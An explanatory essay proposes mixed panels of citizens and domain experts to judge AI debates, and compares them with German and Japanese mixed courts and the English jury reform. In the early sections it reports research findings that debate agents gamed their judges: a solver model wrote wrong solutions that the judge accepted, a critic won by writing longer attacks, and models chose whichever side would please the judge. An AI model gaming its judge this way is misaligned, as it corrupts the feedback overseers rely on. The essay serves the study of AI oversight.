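# Citizens and experts on one bench: mixed courts as a model for judging AI debates

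## What a mixed court is and what the judge of an AI debate does

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which argued better. In a mixed court, professional judges, who are trained lawyers, decide cases together with lay judges, who are not. Germany and Japan both have such courts. Judges in both settings have to choose between rival accounts, often without a known correct answer to check their decision against, and other people have to live with the result. One idea is to have AI debates judged by a similar mixed panel, in which randomly chosen citizens and domain experts (specialists in the subject under debate) reach a single verdict together.

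### The debate game

Developers train AI systems partly by asking people which outputs they prefer and pushing the system towards outputs of that kind. This requires people who can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses cases where they cannot. Someone who could never make a robot do a backflip can still see whether it has done one, but may miss a subtle flaw in an answer to a hard question. The paper proposes training a second system to point out the flaw and letting the first system reply, with the debate continuing until the person has heard enough to decide.

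1. Two AI systems, the agents, receive the same question.
2. Each agent states its answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to raise its own chance of winning.

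Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, suggests Alaska. The other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even though nobody has gone through the beaches, the prices and the weather in February. If both agents are strong and would have raised a better objection had there been one, the single line of argument they pursued is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot assess a professional's move but can watch two professionals finish a game, count the score and learn who is probably better.

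Developers then use the verdict as a training signal, adjusting the agents to argue more often in the ways that won. After training, they can skip the debate and have the system give the answer it would have opened with. Because human judges are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training another model to predict the judges' verdicts and leaving most debates to it. A modest number of human decisions would then shape a very large number of answers that no human judge ever saw.

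Google DeepMind has since trained a model with verdicts of this sort, though from a machine judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to mathematics problems and, in a second role, criticise them. A weaker model acted as judge and voted eight times on each debate. Each side's share of the votes was its reward, so a solution with six votes received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts in line with the true answers for much longer and raised peak accuracy on problems outside the training set by about two percentage points.

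### Why the scheme depends on the judge

Irving and colleagues' scheme rests on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim, and whether it is true depends on who is judging.

They state this dependence mathematically. Let H be the judge, a procedure that takes a question q and any statements from the agents and returns yes or no. Unaided, the judge can settle only what H(q) settles. If one agent may make a statement x, the judge can say yes whenever ∃x H(q, x) holds, meaning that some statement persuades the judge. If an opponent may reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some statement persuades the judge whatever the opponent replies. Each further turn adds another quantifier.

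If H is a fast algorithm, these steps lead from the problems it could solve alone to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is counting the primes below an enormous number. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower and upper halves. If the overall total is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, and Bob picks out a false one. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

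Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms. Still, every formula includes the human judge, H. The agents search for whatever the judge will accept under attack, so good play will also find any regular weakness in the judge. For this reason, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier. Debate leaves a biased judge better informed if the judge is willing to adjust once someone exposes the bias. A judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed ends up worse off and teaches the agents to keep confirming it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though they call this an intuition.

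Trials with machine judges have already shown that debate can amplify a judge's weaknesses. In trial runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won almost every case, because the judge model favoured length. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, gave models a description of the judge and let them choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that would suit the judge over the side they had favoured beforehand. The described judge was fictional and the actual judge was another model, so the experiment leaves open how far real people would bend a debate in this way. But a system trained only to win has a strong incentive to learn what its judge favours.

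### Questions with an answer and questions of value

On some questions, others can show that a poor judge's verdict is wrong. Irving and colleagues built a small game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One tells the truth, the other lies, and each may reveal a single pixel. Afterwards, someone can check the verdict against the photograph.

Suppose a woman has promised to shelter a friend and then learns that the police are looking for him. Should she keep her promise? One agent argues for loyalty and the other for the law. Even if they agree on every fact, careful judges may decide differently, and there is no photograph to settle the question. Carro and colleagues ran their 2025 debates on 145 subjective questions, including conflicts between keeping promises and obeying the law, so they could not compute the judge's accuracy. Irving and colleagues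 had already suggested that a reader might trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt it on complex moral questions, where people may hold on to a mistaken moral sentiment whatever they hear.

Competent judges of the photograph have much the same H, because they read a pixel alike. Two sincere judges of the promise may have different ones, and then even a perfectly played debate can produce a different winner for each, so the choice of judge partly determines the answer. This is hard to see in the holiday example, because there the judge is the traveller, and nobody is better placed to say whether warmth matters more than cost. Nobody is in that position when the question is how an AI system should advise millions of people on loyalty and the law.

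A controversial question can still be a factual one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues staged debates on disputed claims about COVID-19. There is evidence for or against these claims, so the researchers could mark each judge right or wrong. Many practical questions involve both facts and values. Irving and Askell point out that people cannot cleanly separate the two, which is one reason to want both citizens and experts among the judges.

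Most tests of debate have used questions with checkable answers because, as Irving and Askell explain, researchers can't measure whether a debate reached the truth without an independent source of it. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, observed that the 2024 experiments had clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions are less clear-cut. Yet Kenton and colleagues count subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need a method like debate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly lists "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision, but in *Cognitive Science*, its research agenda on that supervision, it assumes that each output has a quality one could in theory know.

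### Juries, professional benches and mixed courts

Courts decide questions of both kinds every day, but they differ in who makes the decision. On a professional bench, legally trained judges decide alone. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) defines a jury as a group of ordinary citizens, typically without legal training, who come from the community and decide the outcome together. The judge may instruct the jurors on the law, but they then deliberate without the judge, which means they discuss the case among themselves after hearing the arguments and before voting. In a mixed court, citizens and professional judges deliberate together and reach one decision. In Japan, six lay judges and three professionals decide both the verdict and, after a conviction, the sentence.

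The practical difference between a jury and a mixed court is that in a mixed court a professional judge deliberates with the citizens. If jurors misunderstand a legal rule, perhaps nobody in the room will notice. A judge in a mixed court can correct the mistake immediately, but can also pressure the citizens while doing so.

Hans and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of the world's countries use lay people in some form to decide criminal cases. The reasons they give are that citizens bring a wider range of backgrounds to the facts than a judge does, that they test one another's reading of the evidence, and that their presence can make outcomes more acceptable to the public. The long-standing worry is that citizens may not understand the evidence or the law.

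Some countries formed mixed courts by adding professional judges to lay courts, and others by adding citizens to professional courts. According to Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues in *Juries, Lay Judges, and Mixed Courts*, German communities once left legal disputes to free men of the district, and trained judges joined them when Roman law became too complicated for people without legal training. Japan had professional judges first and added citizens in 2009 to raise public confidence in the courts, after discontent over cases in which the state had executed innocent people.

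### Legitimacy and competence

The German change responded to a need for competence, the ability to reach the right answer where there is one and to follow the arguments where there is not. The Japanese reform was mainly about legitimacy. A verdict has normative legitimacy if the people it binds have good reason to accept it, and perceived legitimacy if they do accept it. Hans and colleagues define legal legitimacy in the perceived sense, as community support for an institution, with that support depending on who decides, by what process and under which rules. The support a court has can differ from the support it deserves.

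Rwanda shows that a court's legitimacy and its competence can differ widely. After the genocide of 1994, the country had virtually no working courts, a great many people awaiting trial and a government in urgent need of legitimacy. The government revived the gacaca, a customary village court that communities already knew, and appointed about 250,000 lay people as judges. Police officers and professional judges could not serve, so the courts were purely lay. Judges did not have to be literate, and their basic training lasted a week. Human Rights Watch noted that a significant number of them had not finished primary school, and both it and Amnesty International doubted that this preparation was adequate for such complex cases.

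Professional judges have legal training, but it does not always win them the public's trust. In each of the newer systems that Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues describe, in Argentina, Japan, South Korea and Spain, the call for lay participation grew out of dissatisfaction with courts run by professionals. Some of the complaints were about incompetence or wrongful convictions, so trust and competence are not independent.

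### From the court to the debate

The analogy between a mixed panel for AI debates and a mixed court is loose in places. A professional judge specialises in judging, whereas a domain expert, in medicine or economics for example, may never have judged anything. Courts usually hear such experts as witnesses. Irving and colleagues drew on that practice when they likened debate to legal argument, in which domain experts explain the details to judges or juries who lack their knowledge. A mixed panel would instead make the expert one of the judges. A few mixed courts come close to this. In Norway, professional judges may appoint expert lay judges in complex cases of economic crime, and in the Austrian labour court a trained lawyer sits with one lay judge for employers and another for employees.

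The verdicts also differ in whom they affect. A criminal court decides the fate of one defendant, who is present and can appeal. The verdict in an AI debate is used to train a system, so it affects that system's future users, who are absent and mostly unaware of the judging. The debaters also differ from lawyers, because in the original design an agent may choose its side and even agree with its opponent, so no agent has to defend a lie.

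No published study appears to have put citizens and domain experts on one panel to judge AI debates. The closest is a later paper from the group that ran the 2025 experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited human judges for debates on ten scientific and technological topics. In one condition, groups of two to four judges discussed the case with a neutral coordinator. In another, a person deliberated with two language models. All the human judges were non-experts in the subject, and every question had a correct answer. Carro and colleagues describe panels of several judges as "underexplored empirically". Another study, *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (October 2026), concerns values. Its 120 judges came from university debate teams and rated AI-generated debates for how clearly and consistently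 the arguments appealed to values. They scored and compared the debates individually, and the researchers did not ask them for a joint verdict.

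## How mixed courts choose members and count votes

Nobody has tested a panel of citizens and domain experts on AI debates, but Germany and Japan have long seated citizens beside professional judges in criminal trials. Their rules cover who sits on the bench, what each member knows when the trial opens, who leads the discussion and how many votes a verdict requires. From these rules one can work out how much of a professional's influence comes from the vote itself.

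### Who becomes a lay judge

The German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Courts Constitution Act* (1975), the statute that organises the ordinary courts, sets out how Germany chooses lay judges. Every five years each municipality draws up a list of candidates, and each name needs approval from two thirds of the assembly members present. The list should reflect the population by sex, age, occupation and social status. Residents have a week to inspect it and another week to object, but only on the ground that a candidate may not or should not serve. Candidates should be at least 25 and under 70. Judges, prosecutors, lawyers, police officers and ministers of religion should not serve.

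A committee at the German local court then picks the lay judges from the list. It consists of a judge, who chairs it, an administrative official, and seven residents elected by the local council. The list must contain at least twice as many names as the courts need, so the committee has a real choice, which it makes by a two-thirds majority. After the selection, the judge draws lots in public to decide which days each lay judge sits, and therefore which cases they hear.

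Japan chooses its lay judges, known as saiban-in, mostly at random. The rules are in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Criminal Trials with the Participation of Saiban-in* (2004), the statute that created the role.

1. Each year the electoral commission of every municipality draws names by lot from the list of voters and sends them to the district court.
2. Once the court has a date for a trial, it draws lots again to decide whom to summon. The prosecutor and the defence may watch the draw.
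3. On the selection day, behind closed doors, the presiding judge questions the candidates. The court removes anyone who is ineligible or who might judge unfairly.
4. The prosecutor and the accused may each strike out up to four candidates without giving a reason.
5. The court appoints six of those who remain, by lot or by some other method that nobody can steer.

The six are still not a pure random sample, because judges, lawyers, law professors, police officers and government ministers may not serve. People aged 70 or over, full-time students, people caring for relatives and people whose business would suffer badly may also ask the court to excuse them. The German committee chooses people for their suitability, but no official chooses saiban-in that way.

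Lay judges also serve longer in Germany than in Japan. A German lay judge holds office for five years. The statute aims at no more than twelve sitting days a year, and Machura (2016), in *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal*, puts the typical number at four to eight, or 20 to 40 over a term. A saiban-in serves for one case, until the court announces its judgment, and may then refuse to serve again for five years.

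Machura sees the experience that German lay judges gain over time as an important difference from juries. But they are somewhat less like ordinary citizens, since they have spent years around the court and owe their place to local politicians. Machura also notes that holding the office is linked to active involvement in local politics. A saiban-in has no such history and has to learn the work of a judge during a single trial.

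Japan reserves its mixed court for the most serious cases, namely crimes punishable by death or life imprisonment and intentional crimes that caused a death. Such cases involve around 2 per cent of the defendants tried in regular proceedings in the district courts, according to Inouye's *Citizen Participation in Criminal Trials and Reformation of Criminal Justice in Japan* (2018). Between May 2009 and March 2018, the courts tried 11,045 defendants this way, and 62,214 citizens served as lay judges (saiban-in). German lay judges hear many more cases. Rönnau's 2016 lecture, *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Justice System*, reports that they took part in 137,615 of the 730,956 criminal proceedings in 2014. Professional judges sitting alone handled most of the rest.

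### What the members know when the trial opens

During the main hearing, a German lay judge holds full judicial office and has the same vote as a professional judge. But according to Machura, only the professional judge reads the case file, and has already worked on it before the hearing starts. Lay judges in the criminal courts normally do not see it. Rönnau reports that German lawyers strongly disagree about whether lay judges may have access to the file, or even have a right to it.

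Lay judges who are not allowed to see the case file form their view from what they hear in court. But they depend on somebody in the room to point out when a witness contradicts an earlier statement, which the professional judge can notice at once. The professional also enters the discussion with a view of the case that the lay judges cannot check against the file.

Professional judges in Japan also learn about the case before the citizens do. They must hold a conference with the prosecution and the defence before the first trial day to settle the issues and the evidence, and the saiban-in join the case after that. However, the reform has led trials to rely more on live testimony and less on written dossiers, according to Johnson and Vanoverbeke's *The Limits of Change in Japanese Criminal Justice* (2020). The act also requires the judges and the lawyers on both sides to keep the proceedings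 quick and comprehensible. The gap in knowledge between professionals and citizens is therefore probably narrower in Japan than in Germany.

### Who leads, who votes first and who writes the reasons

In both countries a professional judge presides. A German presiding judge takes the evidence, leads the deliberation, puts the questions that the court must answer and collects the votes. German lay judges may question the accused, witnesses and experts, but the presiding judge may reject unsuitable or irrelevant questions, according to the Bremen regional court's leaflet for lay judges, *Merkblatt für Schöffen* (2022). If the members disagree about the wording or order of the questions for the vote, the whole court decides, including the lay judges. Japan's saiban-in may also question witnesses after notifying the presiding judge.

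German statute fixes the order of voting. The rapporteur, a judge who reports on the case to the others, votes first. Lay judges then vote before professionals, the younger before the older, and the presiding judge votes last. Rönnau explains that lay judges vote early to limit the professionals' influence on them. But in a court with a single professional, Rönnau adds, that judge proposes a decision before the lay judges vote. The order therefore protects lay judges least in the court where they have the most votes.

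The Japanese act's chapter on deliberation sets no voting order. The presiding judge must explain the relevant law carefully, organise the discussion so that the citizen members (saiban-in) can follow it, and give them enough opportunities to speak. The saiban-in must attend and state an opinion. Whether a quiet member gets a proper hearing depends heavily on how the presiding judge carries out these duties. Neither country's rules on deliberation provide for a first ballot, in which each member votes privately before any discussion.

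Mixed courts also differ in what the citizens may decide. German lay judges vote on everything that comes up in the main hearing, including points of law and procedure. In Japan the whole panel finds the facts, applies the law to them and sets the sentence, but the professionals alone interpret the law and rule on procedure. If a driver is charged with murder for hitting a pedestrian, the three professionals decide whether foreseeing and accepting a death counts as intending it, and all nine members decide whether this driver foresaw the death. The presiding judge tells the citizen members (saiban-in) how the professionals have interpreted the law, and they must follow that interpretation. The professionals may invite them to listen to the discussion of legal points and give their opinions, but need not.

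In Germany, the professional judges write the judgment after the vote, and Rönnau notes that lay judges neither draft nor sign it. A professional judge outvoted by two lay judges must therefore explain the reasons for a verdict he or she opposed. In Japan, the saiban-in's duties end once the court has announced the judgment, so the professional judges do any writing that remains.

Professionals also have more say on appeal in Japan than in Germany. German lay judges sit in the regional court chambers that hear appeals on fact and law from the local courts, whereas Japanese saiban-in take no part in appeals. In both countries, members must keep deliberations secret. In Japan this includes the vote count, so the public cannot know how often the citizens outvoted the judges.

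### How many votes convict

Section 263 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure (reproduced in English on the University of Nottingham's *Presumption of innocence* page) requires a two-thirds majority for any decision against the defendant on guilt or its legal consequences. In Japan, a simple majority of the panel is enough, but it must include at least one professional judge and at least one saiban-in, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Section 2 Saiban-in (Lay Judge) System*. This is a weaker condition than a double-majority rule, which would require a majority within each group.

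| Panel (professionals + lay judges) | Typical cases | Votes for a conviction | What lay judges can do on their own | What professionals can do on their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1+2 | Crimes of medium gravity; appeals from local courts | 2 of 3 | Convict or acquit | Neither |
| Germany, 2+2 | Serious crimes; larger cases at the local court | 3 of 4 | Block a conviction | Block a conviction |
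| Germany, 3+2 | Murder and other killings; long or complex trials | 4 of 5 | Block a conviction | Block a conviction |
| Japan, 3+6 | The gravest crimes | 5 of 9, with at least one of each kind | Block a conviction | Block a conviction |
| Japan, 1+4 | Grave crimes in which nobody disputes the facts | 3 of 5, with at least one of each kind | Block a conviction | Block a conviction |

Courts had never used Japan's smaller panel when Inouye wrote in 2018.

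In the German court of three, two lay judges who agree can convict or acquit a defendant against the vote of the professional judge. In the chamber of five, a conviction takes four votes, so the two lay judges can no longer convict by themselves, and the three professionals need the vote of at least one lay judge.

Rönnau recounts that a 1924 German reform replaced the separate jury of twelve in the gravest cases with a joint bench of three professional and six lay judges, the same numbers Japan uses today. In 1975 the legislature cut the lay judges from six to two. Under the present two-thirds rule, six lay judges on a bench of nine could convict without any professional's vote, but two on a bench of five cannot.

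Japan's condition that one professional must agree deals with a similar possibility. Without it, five citizens could convict against all three judges. Inouye describes the courts' unease about this during the planning of the reform. The Supreme Court's secretariat favoured a panel on which citizens would give opinions but have no formal part in the verdict, because it feared a constitutional dispute if their judgment bound the judges. Under Japan's jury system of 1928 to 1943, judges could reject a verdict they found inappropriate and call a new jury. The reform instead gave the saiban-in a binding vote. Johnson and Vanoverbeke contrast this with South Korea, where professional judges can overrule the jury. Japan's three judges can still block any conviction if all three vote against it.

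Sentencing votes need a further rule because the members may propose several different sentences. A German court starts with the votes for the harshest proposal and adds those for the next harshest until it reaches two thirds. The Bremen leaflet gives the example of a five-member chamber in which two members want a year in prison, two want eight months and one wants six months. The two votes for a year also count towards eight months, which makes four of five, so the sentence is eight months. If three members want six months and two want four, the three fall short of two thirds and the sentence is four months.

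Japan uses the same method with a simple majority, which must again include both kinds of member. Suppose five saiban-in want twelve years, the sixth wants ten, and the three professionals want eight. Six of the nine members want at least ten years, but none of them is a professional. The count therefore goes down to eight years, the first level with a professional in the majority, so the sentence is eight years. If the three professionals instead want twelve years and all six saiban-in want eight, the sentence is again the eight years that the more lenient group wanted, because three votes are not a majority.

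### How much one vote is worth

A panel's rules can favour one kind of member even if every member has one vote. The usual way to check for this is to count the situations in which a member's vote changes the result, a count that voting theorists call the Banzhaf measure.

German panels convict by a two-thirds vote with no further condition, so professionals and lay judges have the same power over guilt. A member decides the verdict when the others are exactly one vote short of a conviction. In the court of three, the other two members can vote in four ways and split in two of them, so each member decides in two cases out of four. Each member decides in four cases out of sixteen in the chamber of five, and in three out of eight in the chamber of four.

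There is one exception, for questions other than guilt that need only a simple majority, such as points of procedure. If a court with two judges and two lay judges ties on such a question, the presiding judge has the casting vote. For each member, there are eight possible combinations of the other three votes. The presiding judge's vote decides the result in six of them, and every other member's vote in two.

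On Japan's panel of nine, a majority must include at least one professional judge and at least one saiban-in (lay judge). With only three professionals on the panel, any five votes include at least two from saiban-in, so the saiban-in requirement never matters. The professional requirement does matter, because five or six saiban-in could otherwise form a majority on their own.

For any one member, the other eight can vote in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Those eight are two professionals and six saiban-in if the member is a professional, or three professionals and five saiban-in if the member is a saiban-in.

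| Whose vote | How the other eight vote | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| A professional's | Exactly four vote guilty, and the professional adds the fifth vote | 70 |
| | Five or six saiban-in vote guilty and both other professionals vote not guilty, so the majority lacks only a professional | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| | **Total** | **77** |
| A saiban-in's | Exactly four vote guilty | 70 |
| | Less the ways in which those four are all saiban-in, since a fifth saiban-in would still leave the majority without a professional | −5 |
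| | **Total** | **65** |

A professional's vote decides whether the court convicts in 77 of the 256 cases (30 per cent), and a saiban-in's vote does so in 65 (25 per cent). Each professional therefore has a little under a fifth more power than each saiban-in. There are twice as many citizens as professionals, so as a group the citizens still hold most of the deciding positions, with 390 (6 × 65) against 231 (3 × 77).

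The near-equality on a panel with three professionals disappears when there is only one. On Japan's smaller panel, with one judge and four saiban-in, the same condition gives the judge a veto. The judge's vote decides in 11 cases out of 16, whenever at least two of the four citizens vote guilty. A citizen's vote decides in only three, when the judge and exactly one of the other three citizens vote guilty. The judge therefore has nearly four times the power of each citizen, and almost as much as the four citizens combined (11 deciding positions against 4 × 3 = 12).

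Raising the majority has the opposite effect. If the panel of nine needed six votes and kept the condition, a professional would have the deciding vote in 57 cases and a saiban-in in 55. The condition would then change the verdict only if all six citizens voted guilty and none of the three professionals did.

All these counts treat the votes as independent and every combination as equally likely. Real members have heard the same evidence and discussed it, and some may tend to vote together. If the three Japanese professionals always voted alike, they would need only two saiban-in to convict and none to prevent a conviction. Their joint vote would settle the verdict in 57 of the 64 ways the six citizens could vote. A single saiban-in's vote would decide the verdict in only 5 of the 64 combinations of the professionals' joint vote and the other five citizens' votes. Citizens would also gain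 by voting together, since a united group of six would settle the verdict in seven of the eight ways the professionals could vote.

Three judges who work at the same court are more likely to vote as a bloc than six strangers who met on the selection day. Doing so would give the professionals great power under the existing rules, through how they behave towards one another and towards the citizens. Under the voting rules alone, a professional on the German panels or on Japan's panel of nine has the same power over the verdict as a lay judge, or slightly more. If professionals do dominate these courts, the main cause must therefore be what happens before the members vote.

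## Three views on who should judge: both together, citizens alone, experts alone

When a judge on a mixed court explains a point during deliberation and the citizens change their minds, the court may be working as its designers hoped or as its critics feared. Lawyers and reformers disagree about which it is, and so about who should sit on the bench. Some want citizens and professionals to decide together, some want citizens to decide alone, and others want to leave the decision to professionals.

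### Citizens and professionals together

In *Mixed Court and Jury Court* (1981), the American legal historian John Langbein asked whether the German mixed court could do the work that the jury had largely stopped doing in the United States. He argued that because American jurors decide on their own, the court has to try to prevent their mistakes beforehand by keeping out evidence they might take too seriously and instructing them at length on the law. A mixed court can drop most of these precautions because a professional judge deliberates with the citizens. German trials therefore moved quickly, and the courts could give every serious case a full trial.

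In routine American cases, the jury had given way to plea bargaining, in which a defendant admits guilt in return for lighter treatment, and to trial by a judge alone. Langbein compared the mixed court with these substitutes as well as with the jury. He concluded that it serves the jury's purposes well, though not fully, and that it is better than either substitute. Even if professionals do most of the talking, a lay judge with a vote in every serious case may protect more defendants than a jury that few of them ever face.

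One of his premises, that quick trials kept bargaining out of German courts, has weakened since 1981. German courts came to negotiate too, and a 2009 statute allows a court to agree on the outcome with the parties, usually in return for a confession.

Noboru Yanase, a Japanese constitutional scholar, defended the saiban-in panel in 2016 as a form of deliberative democracy. In this theory, a public decision gains authority when citizens exchange reasons and are willing to change their minds, and counting their opinions is not enough. A panel of randomly chosen citizens who each have a vote and must state an opinion comes close to that ideal.

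Some of the people who designed the panel reasoned in a similar way. *The New Japanese Jury System* (Weber, 2009) traces their arguments through the minutes of the Justice System Reform Council, the thirteen-member body that proposed the panel. Members argued that a citizen and a judge might read a nervous witness differently, and that the court would decide better if it heard both readings. The council's final report described judges and citizens sharing their knowledge and experience when deciding both guilt and sentence. On this account, a judge's influence on the citizens is welcome as long as they influence the judge too, so most of the council refused to let citizens speak without voting.

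Weber also found that officials wanted to include judges so that similar cases would end in similar sentences, a reason that has little to do with democracy. The Supreme Court's researchers therefore planned for judges to show the citizens how courts had sentenced in comparable cases. They thought that without this record, prosecutors could easily talk citizens into the sentence the prosecution wanted. Citizens could still depart from past practice, but they would know they were doing so.

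### Citizens alone

Many Japanese lawyers wanted a jury instead, partly on the grounds that establishing facts is not a legal skill. Murai made the same point in *Citizens on the Bench*, a conversation between the legal experts Murai and Muraoka about the first decade of the saiban-in system. Murai argued that professionals may know how to interpret the law but be no better than average citizens at working out what happened. Murai still supports the mixed panel despite its flaws.

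They could also point to the professional judges' record. Japanese courts convicted 99.9 per cent of the defendants they tried. Judges had sentenced four innocent people to death on faulty findings of fact, and in 2004 they granted 99.6 per cent of requests to detain suspects. Tsuyoshi Takagi, a member of the reform council, called judges "palanquin bearers" for the investigators. Critics blamed the judges' isolation. As Weber recounts, many judges came from the same elite schools, trained at the same institute, worked long hours and moved to another region every three years.

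If isolation is the cause, citizens who sit beside such judges may adopt the judges' outlook. Jury advocates could also point to Japan's jury of 1928 to 1943, which conservatives had weakened until it hardly mattered. The legal scholar Colin Jones argued that the designers of the saiban-in system meant to keep citizens' impact small while borrowing their legitimacy. Takagi proposed all-citizen panels for political crimes and crimes by public officials, where a judge's closeness to the state matters most, but only one other council member supported this. Others doubted that the public was ready, including one who said that the Japanese "cannot even scold their own children".

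South Korea's jury, which began work in 2008, gives citizens legal help without seating a judge among them throughout. Lee and Woo (2016), in *Judge-Jury Interaction in Deliberation*, describe the procedure:

1. Five, seven or nine jurors hear the trial, with a written overview of the case and the relevant law.
2. They deliberate alone, though a majority of them may ask to hear the judge.
3. If they all agree, they give their verdict.
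4. If they do not, they must hear the judge, who may discuss the case but may not say whether the defendant is guilty.
5. The judge leaves, and a simple majority of the jurors decides.

After a guilty verdict, the jurors and judges discuss the sentence together. The verdict is only advisory, because the constitution guarantees trial by a judge. Even so, the court's ruling matched the jury's verdict in 92.8 per cent of the 1,464 trials held up to the end of 2014. In 97 of the 105 mismatches, the jury voted to acquit and the judges convicted. Lee and Woo caution that some of the agreement may come from the judge's talks with divided juries.

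To study how juries deliberate, researchers filmed "shadow juries", groups of citizens who sat through 38 real trials and then deliberated separately. In nine of the first 18 trials, jurors discussing guilt raised matters that concerned only the sentence, and in eight of these the discussion corrected the mistake. In another trial, the jurors wanted almost certain proof. The judge told them that this was too much to ask when the only evidence was the victim's word against the defendant's, and a juror conceded that they had been too rigid. The judge never named a verdict, but the advice clearly pointed toward conviction.

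### Professionals alone

In the Netherlands, professional judges decide criminal cases without citizens, except in military tribunals. In 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives asked for an overview of how other Western European countries involve lay people, hoping that involving them might raise trust in the courts. The resulting overview, *Lay justice in Western Europe* (Pivaty, Hübner and colleagues, 2025), sets out the arguments for and against lay participation.

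Defenders of professional courts argue that judging is skilled work, and that lay people lack the necessary expertise, give way more easily to emotion and may punish more severely. Several of the 17 Dutch citizens the researchers interviewed agreed. They associated professional judges with expertise and objectivity, and feared that citizens would bring prejudice and a wish for revenge into the decision.

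The choice also depends on cost and procedure. Dutch criminal procedure relies mainly on written documents, which suits a court where everyone can read a case file. Lay judges would need explanations and probably longer hearings. Supporters of lay participation reply that one professional judge with two lay judges costs less than the three professionals on a Dutch multi-judge panel.

Before Japan's reform, its Supreme Court defended professional judges on two further grounds, according to Weber. A single, uniform judiciary produces consistent decisions, so defendants can expect similar treatment wherever they stand trial. Professional judges also give written reasons, whereas the Court warned that a jury's finding would become "the voice of the emperor". If a jury convicts after hearing two contradictory pieces of evidence, nobody can find out how it reconciled them, and a higher court has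 little to review.

The need for written reasons is a strong argument against a jury but a weak one against a mixed court, because a professional judge can write the judgment, as happens in Germany. The Japanese Supreme Court came to accept a mixed bench.

The Dutch public already has relatively high trust in its judges, so a purely professional court may not lack legitimacy. Pivaty and colleagues note that some people who distrust the courts distrust institutions in general, so a new kind of judge might not win them over. Adding citizens could also lower trust among people who value the present system. Critics in Belgium and Sweden complain that lay people contribute little of substance. In Sweden, political parties appoint the lay judges, which has raised fears of political influence.

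Still, the interviewees preferred mixed panels to juries and to citizens judging without any professional, because a mixed panel would include a professional. Some wanted that professional to keep the deciding vote. Seventeen interviews cannot show what the Dutch public thinks. Pivaty and colleagues also warn that many common arguments about lay justice rest on assumptions without sufficient evidence.

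### Where the three views met: England

English juries decide the most serious cases, in the Crown Court. Magistrates, who are mostly unpaid citizens, handle lesser offences. For a range of offences in between, the defendant can choose a jury. By December 2024, more than 75,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, and some trials were scheduled as far as five years ahead, according to *A bold blueprint for a modern justice system* by the law firm HSF Kramer.

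The government asked Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, to propose a solution. The first part of his review, published in July 2025, proposed replacing the jury with a judge and two magistrates where the likely sentence was three years or less. According to a summary by the legal reform charity JUSTICE, he also recommended trial by a judge alone for certain serious and complex cases, such as complex fraud. His bench of three would have had one judge and two citizens, like Germany's smallest mixed court. The magistrates would also have resembled German lay judges more than saiban-in, because magistrates sit in many cases.

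In December 2025 the Justice Secretary, David Lammy, announced a different plan. The new division and the three-year limit would stay, but the judge would sit without magistrates, according to *Government Responds to Leveson*, a note from the youth justice law centre YJLC. The government argued that more court days could not solve the problem. The Ministry of Justice projected in a factsheet that even raising Crown Court sitting days from 111,250 a year to a maximum of 117,000 would not come close to meeting demand.

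The Jury Alliance, which campaigns for juries, opposes trial by a judge with two magistrates as well as trial by a judge alone. It describes juries as a check on the government, on unjust laws and on biased judges. Another part of the reform would end defendants' right to choose a Crown Court trial. In 2022, 26 per cent of black defendants used that right, compared with 15 per cent of white defendants, according to Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have 'far-reaching' effect on race relations* (2026). In June 2026, Parliament's Justice Committee thought that removing the right could increase mistrust of the justice system among black people.

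On 4 October 2026 Lammy's successor, Alex Norris, dropped the plan for judge-alone trials in cases with shorter sentences. In the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), Norris said he had heard "the strength of feeling" about the plan. By then the backlog had reached almost 81,000 cases, and almost a third had been waiting for a year or longer.

The government did not return to Leveson's mixed bench. JUSTICE's *Government's Criminal Court Reforms* lists what was left in the Courts and Tribunals Bill in November 2026:

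- Defendants would lose the right to choose a Crown Court trial.
- Magistrates could impose up to 18 or 24 months in prison, where the limit had been 12.
- People convicted by magistrates would need permission to appeal.
- A judge alone would try technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases.

A House of Lords committee examined the bill that month, and JUSTICE published a briefing for the next step, the report stage. The bill therefore appears to have still been before Parliament in early December.

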